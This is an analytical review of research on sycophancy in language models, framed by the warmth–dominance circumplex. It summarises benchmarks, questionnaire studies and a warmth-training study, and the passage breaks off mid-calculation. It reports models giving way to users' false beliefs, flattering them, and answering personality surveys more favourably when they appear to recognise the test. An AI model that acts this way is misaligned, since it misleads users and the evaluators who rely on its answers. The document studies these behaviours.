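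Benchmark results also suggest that sycophancy is not one quantity. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. SycEval, a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. It measures whether the model gives way, which is close to deference, and counts even a change from a wrong answer to a right one as "progressive" sycophancy. ELEPHANT mostly measures how gently a model treats someone. Researchers studying models' internal activity have also found that praise and agreement are separable.

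### What observers recognise as sycophancy

ELEPHANT's categories come from theory, whereas Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked which behaviours people see as belonging together. They wrote 30 questionnaire items on nine themes, including flattery, excitement, deference to authority and inauthenticity. Participants read a conversation between a person and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on each item.

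The first sample, of 291 people, was used to reduce the number of items. In the second, also of 291 people, the chatbots followed instructions either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. The eight remaining items formed three groups, or factors. A third sample of 295 people rated new conversations to test whether the factors replicated. The table gives each factor's correlations with other impressions of the chatbot in the second and third samples.

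| Factor | What its items describe | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | supporting the user's view, not disagreeing, not questioning assumptions | .48, .32 | .19, .18 | .34, .34 | −.01, .02 |
| Obsequiousness | flattering too much, being eager to please, trying to get into the user's good graces | .29, .04 | .20, .05 | .09, −.06 | −.26, −.34 |
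| Excitement | being enthusiastic and excited to engage | .35, .36 | .28, .20 | .45, .45 | .24, .25 |

The factors overlap, but a three-factor model fitted the third sample much better than a one-factor model. Its fit was acceptable on most measures. The RMSEA, an index of misfit, was .11, just above the usual limit of .10, and fell to .08 once Rehani and colleagues allowed for the similar wording of two items. The whole scale was also consistent, with reliabilities of .86 and .83.

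Observers clearly distinguished the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones. In the second sample, the two groups differed by 2.32 standard deviations on the whole scale, by 2.17 on Uncritical Agreement and by 1.85 on Obsequiousness, but only by 0.46 on Excitement, which a challenging chatbot can also show. Three language models then rated all 838 conversations in the pool, and their ratings of the two groups differed by very large amounts on every factor, including more than 3.5 standard deviations on Excitement. The models could apply the scale, but they seem to have separated its factors less well than people did. Perhaps they formed a general impression of each chatbot and scored every item to match.

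Rehani and colleagues didn't measure dominance or warmth, but agreeableness and extraversion cover roughly the same plane, so each factor's correlations with those two traits give its rough position. With agreeableness 22.5 degrees below the warmth axis and extraversion at right angles to it, Uncritical Agreement falls at 359 degrees in the second sample and 7 degrees in the third, and Excitement falls at 16 and 7 degrees. Obsequiousness falls at 12 degrees in the second sample, but its correlations in the third are too weak to give a meaningful angle. Markey and Markey's positions for the two traits would move Uncritical Agreement to 335 and 343 degrees, on the border between the warm and warm-submissive octants.

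On these estimates, agreeing with everything made a chatbot look warm and hardly submissive. The evidence is thin because the personality questionnaire had only two items per trait, and its extraversion items cover being outgoing or reserved. A chatbot that yielded to users could therefore still score as extraverted if it was chatty. A proper test would ask the same observers how firm or forceful the chatbot was.

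Observers trusted obsequious chatbots less and didn't find them especially empathetic, even though "eager to please" sounds like a description of a warm and submissive person. They may have seen the flattery as a tactic. But they were reading somebody else's conversation, and people who are flattered themselves may be less suspicious.

### Accuracy, sincerity and motive

The most obvious objection to putting sycophancy on the circle is that the word implies a failure that neither axis measures. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions for calling a reply sycophantic. The user must express a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model must shift towards it, and the shift must damage what they call epistemic integrity. This damage includes false statements, unwarranted certainty, missing caveats and failure to question premises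 the model should have questioned.

The scissors message meets the first condition because the user claims that half of all people are left-handed. The surrender, the praise and the cold compliance meet the other two conditions because they all build on the claim and leave the user worse informed. The timid correction does not meet them, no matter how submissive the model sounds.

Li and colleagues therefore object that the behaviours in ELEPHANT are not sycophantic on their own. They also consider the opposite worry, that adopting a strict definition too early would make researchers overlook new forms of sycophancy. A definition based on damage is also harder to apply than one based on wording. In a pilot with 48 items, agreement among three annotators on the final label was .67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed least, at .46, on whether the user had expressed a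 view.

The Social Sycophancy Scale also doesn't measure whether a chatbot's behavior causes harm. A chatbot that supports a user's correct opinion scores higher on Uncritical Agreement than one that disputes it.

The circle also leaves out sincerity. The Cambridge and Oxford dictionaries both define sycophancy as insincere praise, so Rehani and colleagues wrote items about authenticity. They dropped these items because they caused statistical problems and didn't relate consistently to the others. Their final scale measures perceived flattery and agreement, but not whether the chatbot seems to mean it. In people, honesty-humility, the trait most opposed to insincere flattery, also fits poorly into the plane.

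Merriam-Webster's definition of a sycophant, "a servile self-seeking flatterer", also includes personal gain. A courtier who praises the king's poetry to get an estate behaves submissively but wants status. Placing only his behaviour on the circle would not distinguish him from an admirer, but psychologists have circumplex questionnaires for motives as well as behaviour, so they can place the two separately. His behaviour might be at 315 degrees and his motive near the top of the circle, or even on its cold side.

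*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "sycophant" to ancient Athens, where it referred to people who made false accusations for personal advantage. Those sycophants would belong in the cold-dominant octant, directly opposite the docile flatterer.

Batzner and colleagues note that this older idea of sycophancy, as calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes a human with motives. They reviewed five ways of testing models for sycophancy, such as asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, and found that none measured how people perceive the behaviour. They want researchers who claim to have found sycophancy to measure that perception. For studies that don't, they recommend terms such as "response alignment" or "agreeableness bias". The second term would be confusing here, because agreeableness already refers to a mixture of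 warmth and submissiveness.

A model could learn to seem eager for approval even if nothing in it corresponds to wanting approval. Developers train models on pairs of replies in which people or other models preferred one. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,445 advice queries from three such collections and found validation in 38 per cent of the preferred replies and 33 per cent of the rejected ones. Indirectness appeared in 58 and 54 per cent. These differences are small, and the data are only a sample of what goes into training, but they push the model in the same direction over thousands of comparisons.

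Doubt about a model's motives counts against only some uses of the circumplex. Leary's theory that people behave submissively to ward off anxiety has no obvious application to a language model. Observers can still place a model's replies on the circle, because they rate what the model does to the user. They can describe the surrender in the scissors example as warm and submissive without deciding whether the model was trying to please anyone.

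### Refusal and the problem of several partners

Where a refusal falls on the circle depends on how the model words it, although resisting what the user wants seems dominant in itself. Suppose the owner of the scissors shop asks for twenty fake customer reviews. A warm-dominant refusal might be: "I'd love to see the shop full, but I won't invent customers. Shall we write to the ones you've had and ask for real reviews?" A cold-dominant one might be: "No. That's fraud." An apologetic, warm-submissive one might be: "I'm terribly sorry, but I'm not allowed to do that. Please don't be cross with me."

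The apologetic refusal "I'm not allowed" also implies that someone else gives the model orders, usually its developer or a company that has built a product on it. The model therefore needs a separate position on the circle for each party it deals with.

| What the model does | Towards the user | Towards the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a request that the developer forbids | resists | obeys |
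| Refuses a request that the developer allows | resists | disobeys or misunderstands |
| Grants a request that the developer allows | yields | obeys |
| Grants a request that the developer forbids | yields | disobeys or misunderstands |

Shop assistants who won't take back a worn pair of shoes are in the same position as the model in the top row. The customer may find them stubborn, while the manager finds them dutiful. Averaging the two impressions would put them in the middle of the dominance axis, which describes neither relationship. Counting refusals has a similar flaw, because it adds obedient refusals to mistaken ones. Training models to be warmer also left their refusal rates largely unchanged, so refusal should not be used to measure dominance towards the user.

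Preference data show how a refusal can combine soft wording with firm content. Cheng and colleagues sampled 5,000 pairs from the "harmless" part of the HH-RLHF training data, where many of the preferred replies are refusals. The preferred replies used indirect language more often than the rejected ones (49 per cent against 31) but accepted the user's framing less often (31 per cent against 49), which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the refusals. Such replies would fall lower on the circle if judged by their wording than if judged by their outcomes.

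Refusals also distort the scores for moral sycophancy. Claude and Gemini tied for the best result, each clearing both sides in only 15 per cent of pairs. But in 51 per cent of its pairs, Claude gave at least one answer that was neither of the two permitted verdicts. In the pairs where both its answers were permitted verdicts, it cleared both sides about 31 per cent of the time. Gemini almost always answered, and in 27 per cent of pairs it blamed both people, which is just as inconsistent as clearing them both but far less flattering. Claude's missing verdicts are hard to place on the circle. Declining to judge spares the user criticism, which looks submissive, but it also resists the user's demand for a one-word verdict.

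The developer's influence may also show in differences between a model's consumer website and the programming interface that software developers use. Klem and Peters put ELEPHANT's forum posts to four models through both and collected 57,000 responses. Social sycophancy was generally higher on the websites, and in the most extreme comparison the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.6 times as high. DeepSeek showed the reverse on moral sycophancy, with a rate of 43 per cent on its website and 82.3 per cent through the programming interface. The websites may add hidden instructions, safety filters or memory, but Klem and Peters could not determine which of these caused the differences. The results do show that a position on the circle describes a product under particular conditions, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the personality of "DeepSeek".

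Many requests for advice involve someone who isn't in the conversation. In one of ELEPHANT's rewritten conflicts, a parent asks whether it was wrong to tell a daughter "You know nothing, you are young and stupid" during an argument about birth control. GPT-4o replied that the parent was not at fault, which is warm towards the parent and rather cold towards the daughter. When it received the daughter's version of the same argument, it took her side. Cheng and colleagues note that a friend would have to consider the effect on everyone involved, because friends live among the people they give advice about.

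## How can a language model be placed on the circle?

The replies about the scissors shop were assigned to octants by eye. To place a real model more carefully, researchers can give it a questionnaire, score the text it writes, have it write from a chosen part of the circle, or ask people to rate it. These methods don't all measure the same thing. A questionnaire records how a model describes itself, and Leary distinguished how people describe themselves from how they act. A model that can write like a cold and dominant person on request may never treat its users that way.

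### Questionnaires that the model answers

Researchers have mostly used scales other than Wiggins's adjectives, which would be the obvious choice. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), which tests models for styles of attachment in close relationships, lists earlier studies that used the Big Five, HEXACO, the Myers-Briggs types and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. It names no circumplex questionnaire. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) draws on Wiggins only to write profiles of imaginary people for 34 language models to rate, so it doesn't place the models themselves on the circle. The nearest substitute is a Big Five questionnaire, whose scores for extraversion and agreeableness can be rotated into dominance and warmth.

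These scores depend heavily on how the researcher asks the questions. For *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They varied the number of questions in each batch and started a new session for each one, so the model had no access to its answers from earlier batches. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on a five-point scale.

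| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every trait moved in the direction people admire. The average change of 1.20 standard deviations would take an average person to about the 88th percentile. When Salecha and colleagues compared batches of one and ten across models, the change ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4, and larger and newer models tended to change more. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures for current models may be quite different.

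With agreeableness 22.5 degrees below the warmth axis, GPT-4's position on the circle would change as follows:

Change in warmth = 0.92 × 1.20 + 0.38 × 0.89 = +1.44

Change in dominance = 0.92 × 0.89 − 0.38 × 1.20 = +0.36

GPT-4 would look much warmer and somewhat more dominant just because it was asked more questions at a time. This is part of a general shift toward desirable answers, which also raises scores on admirable traits outside the circle, such as conscientiousness.

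The models seem to recognise the test. After five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its answers even when it saw only one question. Paraphrasing and shuffling the items made little difference. Reversing the wording of every item reduced the change to 0.54 standard deviations, so a habit of agreeing with every statement can't fully explain it. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview about the study, Johannes Eichstaedt suggests that the models learned this behaviour from their training text and human feedback, although nobody taught them how to answer personality surveys.

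GPT-4's two sets of answers can't both be good descriptions of its conduct, because a model presumably doesn't treat its users differently when a questionnaire gets longer. The usual reliability check, which measures whether answers agree with one another, doesn't help here because GPT-4's answers could agree closely and all be too flattering. Salecha and colleagues recommend comparing self-reports with behaviour, but didn't test whether either set of scores predicted it. Eichstaedt's suggestions include economic games about trust and direct analysis of the model's language.

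*MindShift* (2025) adapts the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, and takes two precautions that a circumplex questionnaire could copy. It keeps the scales that detect lying and defensiveness, and it standardises scores against a population of language models, because their averages differ from people's. On the circle, standardising this way would put the centre at the average model instead of the average person. Nearly every assistant might count as warm compared with people, but about half would count as cold compared with other assistants.

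### Software that scores messages

Scoring the text avoids asking the model about itself, but someone or something still has to recognise dominance. Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, built a virtual patient for medical training that adapts to the user, and needed to score each message on both axes. They tried three strategies:

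- They prompted an existing model to give a score from 0 to 10, with either a short instruction or a longer one that named the circumplex and could include an example.
- They fine-tuned a very small model, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, by training a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA).
- They replaced the last layer of the same small model with one that outputs a score directly, and trained only that layer.

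The training sentences and their labels came from GPT-4.1. For the test, three experts with a background in psychology rated 109 realistic German messages between doctors and patients, and the median of their ratings was the correct score. The table shows how often some of the scorers matched that score exactly or came within one point.

| Scorer | Dominance, exact | Dominance, within one | Warmth, exact | Warmth, within one |
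|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, long prompt | 6% | 25% | 32% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, long prompt | 7% | 27% | 29% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short prompt | 30% | 73% | 20% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, long prompt | 13% | 52% | 23% | 57% |
| Small Qwen, short prompt | 2% | 26% | 4% | 9% |
| Small Qwen with LoRA | 26% | 62% | 7% | 23% |
| Small Qwen with new last layer | 23% | 51% | 16% | 42% |

Random guesses on an 11-point scale would be exactly right about 9 per cent of the time and within one point about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 was therefore a fair judge of warmth but did no better than guessing on dominance. Llama was the best judge of dominance, though only with the short prompt. Agreement among the experts was .60 for dominance and .58 for warmth, where 1 is perfect.

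A scorer with low accuracy can still be useful if it ranks messages well. One that always gave three points too many would never be exactly right, but it could still rank the messages perfectly. Some of the prompted models did worse than chance, which suggests a consistent error of this kind. For a study that depends on correlations, the ranking matters more than the exact score, so the correlation between each scorer's ratings and the experts' would be more informative than accuracy. Until those correlations are known, dominance scores from GPT-4.1 mini need particular caution, including those in the virtual patient's trial with 40 users.

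A scorer with only two axes also can't test whether the behaviour has a circular structure.

*Social Orientation* (Morrill, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used all eight octants instead, with GPT-4 assigning one to each of 30,021 comments by Wikipedia editors arguing about what to include in articles. On a sample of 423 comments, pairs of human annotators chose the same octant 47 to 59 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 matched the humans only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring octants. The humans chose Assured-Dominant more often than GPT-4 did. This result and GPT-4.1's poor scores on the German messages suggest that these models may be weak at recognising dominance, although the two studies differ in language and type of conversation.

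Morrill and colleagues then trained a smaller, cheaper model to imitate GPT-4's labels, and it matched them 35 per cent of the time. GPT-4's labels were noisy but still carried some information. Adding them to the text helped a model predict whether a conversation would end in a personal attack. Its accuracy was 68.3 per cent, compared with a previous best of 66.5.

These were conversations between people, and a labeller might do better or worse on an assistant's replies. Single labels are also a poor basis for testing the circle, because a comment that receives one label can't receive another, which lowers the correlations between all the octants. Rating every reply on all eight octants would be better.

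### Do warmth and low status go together?

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, score text without asking a model for a judgement. Their method, SocioT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable a text is after different introductions. For warmth, the introductions are "The friend said" and the same phrase with "lover", "mentor" or "idol". The cold versions use "stranger", "enemy", "examiner" and "dictator". The score is:

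Warmth = log (probability with the warm introductions ÷ probability with the cold ones)

A text that is three times as probable with the warm introductions scores log 3, or about 1.1, and one that is equally probable with both scores 0. Mentors and examiners both have authority, as do idols and dictators, so these pairs should keep the warmth score from simply measuring power.

The status score compares "He commanded", "proclaimed" and "demanded" with "He pleaded", "mentioned" and "asked". Despite its name, it is closer to dominance than to social rank, because people of any rank can plead or demand.

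HumT, the companion measure, compares "He said" and "She said" with "It said" to estimate how human-like a text sounds. In text by language models, human-likeness correlated at .45 with warmth and at −.80 with status. More human-like replies therefore tended to be both warmer and lower in status. These two figures also limit how warmth and status can correlate with each other:

.45 × (−.80) ± √[(1 − .45²) × (1 − .80²)] = −.36 ± .54

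The correlation must lie between −.90 and .18, so it cannot be strongly positive. If human-likeness were the only link between the two, it would be −.36, and one would expect a negative correlation if friendly model text also tends to sound submissive. In people, Abele and colleagues found a slightly positive correlation between warmth and assertiveness.

This is suggestive evidence that models are warm and submissive, but a difference between kinds of text could produce the same pattern. On this measure, low-status texts typically contain questions and the word "I", while high-status texts typically use impersonal, analytical language. For example, "What is cryptography?" scores low and "Cook the turkey and other foods in advance" scores high. A chatty reply could therefore score as warmer and lower in status than an encyclopaedic one, even if the chatty reply contradicts the user and the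 encyclopaedic one accepts a false premise. It would be fairer to compare replies to the same question, written in the same style.

Human annotators broadly agreed with the scores. Four students judged samples of model replies and web text. Their agreement with one another was at least moderate for warmth and status in model replies, but only fair for status in web text.

Cheng and colleagues also compared preferred and rejected replies in five preference datasets. The preferred replies were on average less warm and higher in status, although people preferred more human-like greetings. *ELEPHANT*, however, found slightly more validation in preferred replies. The two results are compatible if people like an assistant to acknowledge their feelings but don't need friendly phrases such as "I'd be happy to help!"

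### Text from a chosen octant

*PsychAdapter* instead lets the user choose a personality for the model to write in. It adds a small number of weights that feed Big Five scores into every layer of a language model, and it is trained on text from social media and blogs. Two personality psychologists read sets of five texts and judged whether the chosen trait was low, neutral or high. They were right 87.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. Given the opening words "I like to", the model continued with "party and drink with my friends" when set to be very extraverted and "read a lot" when set to be very introverted.

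To get text from a particular octant, PsychAdapter converts warmth and dominance into extraversion and agreeableness. With the printed angle of 22.5 degrees, its formulas are:

Extraversion = 0.92 × warmth − 0.38 × dominance

Agreeableness = 0.38 × warmth + 0.92 × dominance

These formulas can't be right, because they make a purely dominant person very agreeable and slightly introverted. Swapping the names on the left fixes them. Agreeableness is then 0.92 × warmth − 0.38 × dominance, as it should be, and extraversion is 0.38 × warmth + 0.92 × dominance. Swapping warmth and dominance on the right instead would not be enough, because agreeableness would still rise with dominance.

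If the software used the formulas as printed, a request for text at angle θ would produce text at 45° − θ. A request for Assured-Dominant text at 90° would produce warm-submissive text at 315°. Cold-Hearted text would be off by only one octant, so a quick look at the warm and cold examples might not reveal the mistake. PsychAdapter reports that its text from the different octants matched theoretical expectations, so the error may be only in the printed formulas. However, the psychologists' accuracy figure is not evidence that the octants are correct, because it covers single Big Five traits.

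Even with the right formulas, this method shows what a model can imitate, not how it normally behaves. Most of the text is also about the writer's own life. Someone who likes to read may be introverted, but the interpersonal circle describes how people behave toward one another, and reading doesn't involve anyone else.

### The halo effect in human ratings

Human raters can judge an assistant's conduct directly, as they do with the Social Sycophancy Scale, but their impressions of different traits influence each other. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people talk to a chatbot that ran on Gemini 2.0. The chatbot's instructions set its warmth and competence separately to a minimal, medium or maximal level. After every two exchanges, participants rated it on seven-point scales.

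| Change in the instructions | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, minimal to medium | +1.75 | +0.44 |
| Warmth, minimal to maximal | +2.83 | +0.40 |
| Competence, minimal to medium | +1.12 | +2.47 |
| Competence, minimal to maximal | +0.86 | +2.97 |

Making the chatbot more competent also made it seem warmer, about a third as much as raising its warmth to the maximum did. This looks like a halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait improves people's judgement of another. But the instructions may also have changed the chatbot's actual warmth. Helping is part of caring, so a chatbot instructed to be unhelpful about someone's relationship problems may well seem uncaring.

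Competence is different from dominance, so the study doesn't show how people would see a more assertive chatbot. But it does show that a correlation between two ratings may come partly from the raters. If the same people rated a chatbot's warmth and dominance, those who liked it might rate it highly on both, which would make the two axes look less independent than they are.

### A test of circular structure

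A proper test needs a score for each octant, and the scores must be free to correlate in any way. Raters could judge how well four statements per octant describe the assistant's manner towards the user. One example for each octant would be:

| Octant | Example statement |
|---|---|
| LM, 0° | shows that it cares about the user |
| NO, 45° | is lively and draws the user in |
| PA, 90° | takes charge of the conversation |
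| BC, 135° | talks down to the user |
| DE, 180° | shows no interest in the user's feelings |
| FG, 225° | keeps its distance and volunteers nothing |
| HI, 270° | sounds unsure of itself |
| JK, 315° | sounds anxious to keep the peace |

None of the questionnaire's statements mentions giving in, because including it would place deference in JK by definition. A separate record should show whether the model kept its answer and whether the answer was right.

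The situations should be likely to draw different responses from different models. Six kinds are useful: the user insists on a disputed fact, shows off mediocre work, shares bad news, asks the model to make a choice, insults it, or requests something that its rules forbid. The user should be right in half of the disputes. Each conversation needs at least two messages from the user, so that the model can hold or abandon a position. Eight examples of each kind, given to 12 models, would produce 576 conversations. The models should run without instructions about personality, since telling some of them to be "warm and dominant" would build the expected pattern into the data.

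To limit the halo effect, each rater should judge only one octant. Three raters per octant would mean 13,824 sets of ratings, which is expensive but feasible. The raters should be people at first, because some language models are bad at rating dominance. Before calculating correlations, researchers should subtract the average for each situation, because almost every model will be gentler in response to a bereavement but perhaps not to an insult.

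The table shows what to expect from perfectly reliable scores if warmth and dominance are independent, and if they correlate at −.5 or .5.

| Pair of octants | Independent axes | Warm replies tend to be submissive | Warm replies tend to be dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM and PA | 0 | −.50 | .50 |
| LM and HI | 0 | .50 | −.50 |
| LM and JK | .71 | .87 | .50 |
| LM and NO | .71 | .50 | .87 |
| LM and DE | −1 | −1 | −1 |

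Real correlations would be weaker. With the reliability of .64 that Markey and Markey found for their short scales, a correlation of .71 would shrink to .45 and one of −1 to −.64. A reasonable standard, set in advance, would require that at least 260 of the 288 comparisons between correlations come out in the predicted order and that the LM scale's correlations with PA and HI lie within .15 of zero. Both of Markey and Markey's samples would have met the first requirement.

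If warm replies turned out to be submissive, as in the third column, two dimensions could still describe the models, but the circle would become an ellipse. If neighbouring octants correlated no more strongly than octants at right angles, the circle would be the wrong model. Weak correlations for BC, DE and FG would be inconclusive. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky note that assistants rarely produce cold language, so these scores might vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. The remedy would be to add less polite models.

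If the circular structure holds up in testing, researchers can correlate all eight octant scores with the separate record of whether each model gave in, to find where deference falls on the circle.

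## Does training a model to be warm make it give way to users?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer, and all five then made more mistakes. The increase was largest when users said they were sad or stated a false belief, as might be expected of a warm and submissive assistant. But the warm models also made more mistakes when users expressed no view, and so gave them nothing to defer to.

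### Five models with warmer manners

The researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They selected 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, with a balanced mix of factual questions, creative writing, technical problems, requests for advice, refusals and other exchanges. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts, then compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

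They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. All five models date from 2024. Their SocioT warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the study compares each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the trained versions warmer.

The test questions came from four collections: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories). Each question appeared in 18 versions. The user might mention a mood, a relationship with the model or how much the answer mattered, and might also state a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. GPT-4o graded the replies. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error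 rates were than those of the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 7.43 |
| how much the answer matters | 7.42 |
| a remark about their relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| an emotion | 8.87 |
| sadness | 11.9 |
| a false belief | 11 |
| an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

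The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across the tasks, and warmth training increased them by an average of 60 per cent in relative terms. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

The abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, which describes the worst combinations of model and prompt better than the average. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, lists the results by model. With the four tasks pooled, the increase ranged from 0.25 points for Llama-8b on plain questions to 27.5 points for Qwen-32b when a sad user stated a false belief.

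Sadness widened the gap from 4.8 to 11.5 points in Llama-70b, from 0.25 to 13.0 in Llama-8b and from 9.7 to 20.8 in Qwen-32b. It narrowed the gap in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

### The control experiments

Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to the style of the training text, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other causes. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and on GSM8K, a set of math problems. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

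The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The largest change was in Llama-70b, whose refusal rate fell from 95.4 to 93.5 per cent. However, the two Llama models declined far fewer medical questions. According to the earlier version by Ibrahim and colleagues, the original Llama-70b declined 633 of about 14,000 medical prompts and the warm model only 50. The error rates for this task exclude refusals, so the original model may have skipped some hard questions that the warm model got wrong. This can't explain much of the overall result. Even if all the additional answers were wrong, they would add less than five percentage points to the Llama models' error rates on one of the four tasks, and the other models show no such change.

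Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the others, and shorter replies contained more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

To test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would cause errors, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on a cold version, with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of conditions.

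Finally, the researchers used a system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation, to tell the original models to be warm. Errors rose by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b when users stated false beliefs, but the effect was generally smaller and less consistent than with training.

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have these effects. They note that developers may use more sophisticated training, and that users may rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message. But the effects could also be larger in real products, because companion apps may train on conversations much more intimate than those in ShareGPT.

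### How much of the effect is giving way?

The figure of 11 points is the whole difference between warm and original models when users state a false belief, so it overstates the increase in sycophancy. In the regression that the earlier version reports, the gap was already 7.60 points when users stated no belief, and it was 10.98 when they stated a false one. The study counts an answer as sycophantic only if the user's belief changed it, and only the additional 3.38 points, or 31 per cent of the larger gap, depend on the belief.

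The next table makes the same comparison for each model, on questions with no added mood or other context.

| Model | Gap with no belief stated | Gap with a false belief stated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.25 | 5.24 | 4.99 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.69 | 13.16 | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 6.80 | 2.71 |
| Llama-70b | 4.76 | 4.48 | −0.28 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.11 | 13.37 | −1.74 |
| Average | 6.78 | 8.61 | 1.83 |

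After warmth training, Mistral-Small's accuracy on plain questions fell the most of any model's, but it became no more likely to accept users' false beliefs. Llama-8b answered plain questions as well as before and got worse only when the user was wrong. On average, a user's false belief raised the error rate by 4.87 percentage points in the original models and by 6.70 in the warm models. Warmth training therefore made the models somewhat more deferential, but they already deferred to users before it.

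This calculation could underestimate deference, because users can hint at a belief without stating it. Someone who asks whether Denver's airport is secretly a headquarters with underground bunkers may hope the answer is yes. When the warm Llama-8b called this a fascinating topic and encouraged the user to keep exploring, it may have been deferring to that hope. But questions in TriviaQA and MedQA seldom suggest an answer, and errors rose there too.

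Some of the wrong replies are cheerful and fairly assertive rather than submissive, so they seem to belong at 45 degrees, with the effusive praise for the scissors shop. Asked for a word that means both a musical instrument and a quarter bottle of champagne, the warm Llama-8b called it "a fun one" and answered "flute", when the right answer is "piccolo". The Oxford Internet Institute's web page of the same title (2026) quotes a warm model that called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack and said it can sometimes bring relief. Mistral-Small sounded much more like a warm-submissive assistant when a user asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney, who was actually the next leader.

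The scoring also ignored how firmly a model worded its replies. GPT-4o marked a reply as correct if any part of it agreed with the right answer, so a timid correction counted the same as a blunt one. This is sensible in a study of accuracy, but we can't tell from the error rates whether the models became more submissive in manner.

Prompting a model to be warm may affect deference more specifically than training it to be warm. Averaged over the nine contexts in the earlier version, the warm system prompt raised Qwen-32b's errors by 3.2 points when the user stated no belief and by 9.5 when the user stated a false one. In Llama-70b, it lowered errors by 2.3 points without a stated belief and raised them by 0.3 with a false one. So about two thirds of the added errors in Qwen-32b, and all of them in Llama-70b, depended on the user stating a false belief. These are only two models, but the pattern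 is closer to sycophancy than the one warmth training produced. The Llama-70b result also weakens the claim that training and prompting show the same trade-off, since the prompt made that model more accurate when the user stated no belief.

### Was it warmth or indirectness?

Ibrahim and colleagues took no dominance score, so dominance may have stayed the same, fallen or risen while the models became warmer.

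The rewriting instructions make a fall in dominance plausible. For the warm replies, GPT-4o had to express empathy, use caring language, validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and add gentle comfort to difficult information. For the cold replies, it had to remove these features from the warm ones and be concise and direct. Empathy and caring language belong near the warm end of the horizontal axis, but delivering difficult information gently resembles the indirectness in *ELEPHANT*, which fits the submissive half of the circle. Directness fits the dominant half, so the comparison between warm and cold models may run diagonally across the circle, from warm-submissive to cold-dominant.

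However, the instructions only partly encouraged submission. They mentioned validating feelings but not beliefs, and they called for a relaxed, chatty style, which is more typical of the gregarious octant at 45 degrees. Someone would have to rate the rewritten replies for dominance to know whether they were submissive.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each unit of warmth adds *a* points to a model's error rate, and each unit of submissiveness adds *b* points. Suppose also that the training raised warmth by 1 unit and submissiveness by 0.4, which is roughly the ratio in human agreeableness. The average gap on plain questions then gives:

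6.8 = a + 0.4b

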